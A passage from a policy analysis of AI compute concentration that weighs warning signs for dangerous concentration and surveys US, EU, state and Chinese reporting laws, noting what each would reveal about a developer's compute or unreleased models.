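| Capability lead | Slightly behind OpenAI overall | About five months ahead of open models in hacking |
| Access to best announced model | On general sale | About 50 organisations |
| Outside checks | Working courts, several strong competitors | The same, plus a government willing to confront it |

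A threshold of 20% of world compute would cover Google but not Anthropic. That seems backwards, because Google mostly used its chips for customers, advertising and models that anyone could buy, while Anthropic had a model that could find serious flaws in much of the world's software and controlled who used it.

A test that required three of the four signs would not have flagged either company. Anthropic had two at most, closed access and a lead in one important skill. That result fits what happened, though it doesn't prove the situation was safe. Other developers caught up, Anthropic released a public version, and courts and officials could still act against the company. The case would have looked very different if the nearest competitor had been two years behind and the people with access had also controlled the courts.

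Combining the four signs involves a trade-off. To illustrate how much the rule for combining them matters, using invented numbers, suppose that each sign appears in 90% of dangerous situations and 20% of safe ones, independently of the others, and that one situation in 100 is dangerous.

| Alarm sounds if there are | Dangerous situations caught | Safe situations that set it off | Chance that an alarm is real |
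|---|---|---|---|
| One or more signs | 99.99% | 59% | 2% |
| Two or more | 99.6% | 18% | 5% |
| Three or more | 95% | 2.7% | 26% |
| All four | 66% | 0.16% | 81% |

In practice, the signs aren't independent. More compute helps a developer gain a lead, so those two signs will often appear together even when nothing is wrong. A group that hides its best model probably also hides how far ahead it is, so two signs could be missing when they matter most. Both problems make the combined rules less reliable than the table suggests. A combined test also still needs thresholds, and more of them, because someone has to decide how large a lead is "large" and how weak a court is "weak".

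### False alarms and missed ones

The right level of caution depends on what the alarm sets in motion. If acting needlessly costs C, and acting in time prevents a harm of H, it makes sense to act when the probability of danger is above:

C ÷ (C + H)

An inspection might cost a thousandth of the harm it could prevent, so a 0.1% probability of that harm would justify it. Breaking up a company might cost a tenth as much as the harm, so the probability would need to be about 9%. With the invented figures above, one sign would be enough to justify an inspection and three would be needed to justify a break-up.

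Missing a real danger is worse than most policy mistakes because entrenched power is hard to reverse, but some drastic steps would increase the danger. If the US government responded to Google's large share by taking control of all five hyperscalers, it would put 71% of the world's AI compute under one decision-maker.

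## What must companies report to governments?

Checking whether concentration has passed a threshold requires reliable figures, and governments can demand figures that private trackers have to estimate. But none of the main reporting laws in the United States, the European Union or China requires a company to report the total AI compute it owns or uses. Legislators wrote most of these laws to deal with accidents, energy use or exports, and any information they provide about concentration is a by-product.

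The table covers the duties most likely to produce useful data, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | To whom | What the public sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations, and holders of very large clusters | Training plans, security and test results, or a cluster's location and power | Commerce Department | Nothing | Revoked January 2025 |
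| Commerce rule under that order | The same | The same, every quarter | Commerce Department | Nothing | Proposed September 2024, not final when the order ended |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | The model's existence, and its training compute on request | European Commission | A list of models | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans, release reports, incidents, risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Safety plans and release reports | In force since January 2026 |
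| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus large shareholders | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, plus a list of developers | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI safety law | The same | Much the same, plus an audit | Emergency agency and attorney general | The same, plus a redacted audit | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU data-centre reporting | Sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Energy, water, server capacity | EU database | Totals by country | In force since 2024 |
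| US cloud identity checks | Cloud companies with foreign customers | Who the customers are, and their large training runs | Commerce Department | Nothing | Proposed January 2024 |
| US export licences | Sellers of advanced chips to restricted countries | Buyer, quantity, intended use | Commerce Department | Almost nothing | In force |
| China's AI registration | Public AI services that could sway opinion | Training data, safety tests | Cyberspace Administration | Names of services and companies | In force since 2023 |

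### The federal reports that stopped

President Biden's order of October 2023 came closest to a national count of AI compute. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models and from anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster. The department sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, according to a Federal Register notice (2024), so officials probably received at least one round of answers.

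That notice proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would tell the department if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or planned one within six months. Officials would then send questions about its security, its safety tests and who owned and held the model's weights, and the company would have 30 days to reply. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

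The proposed reporting threshold for a cluster was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,500 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic or 101,000 using 16-bit, and the proposal didn't specify which. The threshold applied only to machines joined by a fast network, so a company with four unconnected sites of 40,000 H100s each would have had nothing to report. SpaceX would presumably have had to report Colossus 1, but it is unclear whether a tenant like Anthropic had "come into possession" of it and would have had to report it too.

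President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Two months earlier, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A later administration could use the same Act to require the reports again, provided Congress keeps renewing it.

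### How long does it take to reach 10²⁶ operations?

California, New York and Illinois all adopted the order's figure of 10²⁶. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e and keeps them working at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run:

speed = 100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

time = 10²⁶ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

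With 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take about 29 days. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take 35 hours at the faster speed. Reaching 10²⁶ operations at that speed would cost about $68 million at $1.95 an hour for each H100e, the price Epoch AI used for late 2024.

The next table shows how many days developers of three sizes would need if each tripled its compute every year, roughly as the world did in 2025, and used all of it for one run.

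| H100e at the start | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 146 | 49 | 16 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,462 | 487 | 162 | 54 |

If no run lasts more than 90 days, only the largest of the three developers can cross the threshold now. The second can cross it after a year and the smallest after three years, though none has gained on the others. Crossing it in 90 days takes about 16,000 H100e, which was only a thousandth of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025.

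A fixed compute threshold can also miss capable models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a 10²⁶ model after two years with an eighth of the compute. The law would then cover an inefficient developer but not an efficient one with an equally good model. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the federal proposal's use of compute thresholds.

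Legislators can change the reporting threshold. The Commerce Department expected to update its thresholds, and according to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology may advise on redefining who is covered. A relative test, such as "the ten developers with the most compute", would not go out of date the way a fixed threshold can. But a company couldn't know whether it was in the top ten until someone had collected its rivals' figures.

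Reporting rules also differ in which compute they count. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to add the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. The federal proposal applied to any single run above 10²⁶ operations, so on a literal reading a developer could have stayed below the threshold by training in two stages of 6 × 10²⁵ each.

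### What the state laws reveal

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, a report with its intended uses, any restrictions and a summary of their risk assessments. These documents don't have to include how many chips a developer has or how much compute a model took, although the public can infer that any company filing as a frontier developer has passed 10²⁶ operations.

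The most relevant part of SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that covers models a developer hasn't released.

But these summaries may contain little about political power. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a chief executive personally directed an AI hacking campaign against a government, it would arguably not meet the cyberattack condition,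 because a human oversaw it. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The revenue test creates another gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report serious incidents, and publish a basic report if it released a model, but it wouldn't have to send California any summary of internal use. A group that planned to sell nothing until it reached superintelligence would fit this description.

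New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. It largely follows California's law but adds a filing on ownership. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. The threshold rises to 50% if the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded.

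This difference matters less than it seems, because American securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares identify themselves. A bigger limitation is that a list of owners may not show who controls the votes. Anthropic's founders, for example, expect to keep control through a special class of stock. New York's new office can require more information on its form, and it must publish a list of the developers that file. The Act bars it from publishing the developers' contact details but doesn't make clear whether the owners' names will be public.

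The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. A developer with a strong reason to hide an owner could easily afford it, although the Act also forbids operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing. By comparison, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

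Illinois added independent audits in a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The annual audits start in 2028, and developers must publish a redacted copy of each one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so an audit can be complete without mentioning compute.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for safety plans, which differ between companies. It is a weaker reason to leave compute out of reporting requirements, because a company can report its compute as a number without any rule about how it should behave.

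### What Congress might add

Congress discussed for much of 2026 whether to replace the state laws. A June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, including one with provisions for outside audits and incident reports, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

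Senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another Senate proposal would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

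By December, the leading bills took a different approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

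A regulator with that power would learn about many models before the public did. But requiring a licence to release a model wouldn't necessarily reveal one that its developer meant to keep private, and testing a model for dangers doesn't show how many copies the developer can run. All three are still proposals.

### Europe's two partial counts

The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of these laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, or after learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice may arrive before training ends. The developer must also record the compute, time and energy used to train the model, and give this record to the Commission's AI Office on request.

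With complete records, officials could calculate shares of training compute without the gaps in Epoch AI's model database. The public will see only the list of models that the Act requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date. The records also omit most of a developer's chip use, because they don't cover the experiments behind a model or the compute used to serve customers. Because the Act mainly covers models on the European market, it may not reach a model that an American company uses only at its own offices in California.

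Europe's energy rules instead require the owner or operator of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to an EU database every year. That is enough power for only about 345 H100s, so the rules cover far smaller sites than Biden's order did. But they don't distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers. They also exempt data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, and the Commission publishes totals without identifying individual sites.

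### Customers, exports and Chinese services

Identity checks could show who rents compute, which is hard to learn from ownership data. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the order behind its AI provisions. It would have covered only foreign customers, so Amazon would not have had to report Anthropic's use of its chips.

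Export licence applications name the buyer and the number of chips, which an analyst would want to know. But they don't cover sales inside the United States, where most AI compute is, because those sales need no licence. They also miss smuggled chips. American law keeps individual applications confidential unless officials decide that disclosure is in the national interest.

China requires companies to register AI services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of registered services and the companies behind them. The list is useful for counting suppliers, but the 2023 rules exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. A company may therefore have to register a small chatbot but not a much stronger model that it uses only internally.

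### Would any of these laws reveal a secret model?

Suppose Fir, a Californian developer with $1 billion of revenue, finishes training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in January 2027. Its researchers use the model until August to build a successor, and Fir releases the original model only then.

The release report that California requires would be due in August. Before that, the Office of Emergency Services might learn of the model from Fir's quarterly summaries, but only if Fir had assessed the risks of using it. SB 53 doesn't require the summaries to say when staff first used a model, how it scored or how many chips run it. New York would receive similar summaries and the names of Fir's main owners. If Fir planned to sell the model in Europe, the European Commission would probably have heard about the model by early 2027.

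Under the abandoned federal rule, Fir would normally have had to disclose the training run up to six months before it began. The Commerce Department would then have learned of the model more than six months, and perhaps about a year, before the public did in August.

The same gaps appear for other kinds of data.

| What an observer needs to know | Closest duty now in force | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
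| Who owns the compute | EU energy reports | Types of chip, and all sites outside the EU |
| Who uses it | Training records under the EU AI Act | Experiments, inference and rented capacity |
| How a company divides it | None | Everything |
| Which internal models exist | California's quarterly summaries | Dates, abilities and numbers of users |
| How far ahead the leader is | Risk results in release reports | Common tests, and models still in-house |

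None of the AI laws covers the terms on which one company can take chips back from another. The best public evidence on those terms comes from SpaceX's and Anthropic's filings for investors. The companies had to make these filings because they sought money from the public, so a developer with a few rich private backers would not have to. The state laws don't require public agencies to report their own clusters.

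### Reasons to keep the figures private

Companies have several reasonable objections to reporting their compute, but the paperwork burden is one of the weaker ones. The Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies were above its rule's thresholds, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. With 15 companies, that would average about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. The burden would grow as the fixed thresholds came to apply to smaller developers.

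Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A rival that knew when a new cluster would start working could guess the date of the next model and bid for the same power or chips beforehand, so plans are more sensitive than past totals. Publishing every company's capacity could also weaken competition, because a few developers that had an understanding to hold back could more easily notice if one of them broke it.

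A list of clusters would also help spies and saboteurs. This objection is weaker for the locations of large buildings, which anyone can find in satellite images, than for details of where a company stores its model weights or how it protects them.

The objection most relevant to concentrated power is that reporting could help a government commandeer AI, by giving it a private record of every large cluster and of who holds each model's weights. If only officials could see that record, courts, legislators and rival parties would know less than the people they were supposed to check. The Commerce Department wanted the data partly to ensure that American models were available to the defence industry. It would have collected them under the Defense Production Act, the law that Pete Hegseth later threatened to use to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

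### Ways to report without exposing everyone

Publishing totals can keep individual companies' figures private, but a total that covers too few companies can reveal them. On Epoch AI's median estimates, the two largest users among frontier developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had 3.33 million H100e between them at the end of 2025. If a regulator had published that total, OpenAI could have subtracted its own 1.74 million and learned that Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million. From a total of 6.13 million for all five developers, OpenAI could have worked out only that the other four had about 4.4 million between them.

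The regulator could publish the five-company total, the HHI and a broad band for the largest share, such as 25–30%. Delaying publication would protect companies further, since a year-old figure is a poor guide to a fleet that has since tripled, but it would also make the figures much less useful as a warning. As a compromise, the regulator could publish late but alert legislators immediately if a company's share crosses a set level.

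Which government body receives the reports matters as much as what that body publishes. American law bars the Census Bureau from sharing a company's individual answers with other agencies or using them for anything but statistics. A similar body could collect compute figures without giving them to the military. The state AI laws restrict sharing less. New York's office, for example, may pass summaries about internal use to other government bodies at its discretion.

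Companies could also report to an independent auditor. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the governor signed it, gives auditors access to unredacted documents but lets the developer require them to read the documents on its premises and restrict their notes. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

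Auditors may start work before the Illinois law requires them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who already has access to a developer's internal systems could also confirm how many chips it uses and when its staff began using each model.

New York may have the quickest legal route to regular figures on compute and internal use. The RAISE Act lets its new office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to require compute totals and dates of first internal use by regulation, without a new law, though a developer could challenge this on the grounds that figures about concentration don't serve the Act's purposes.
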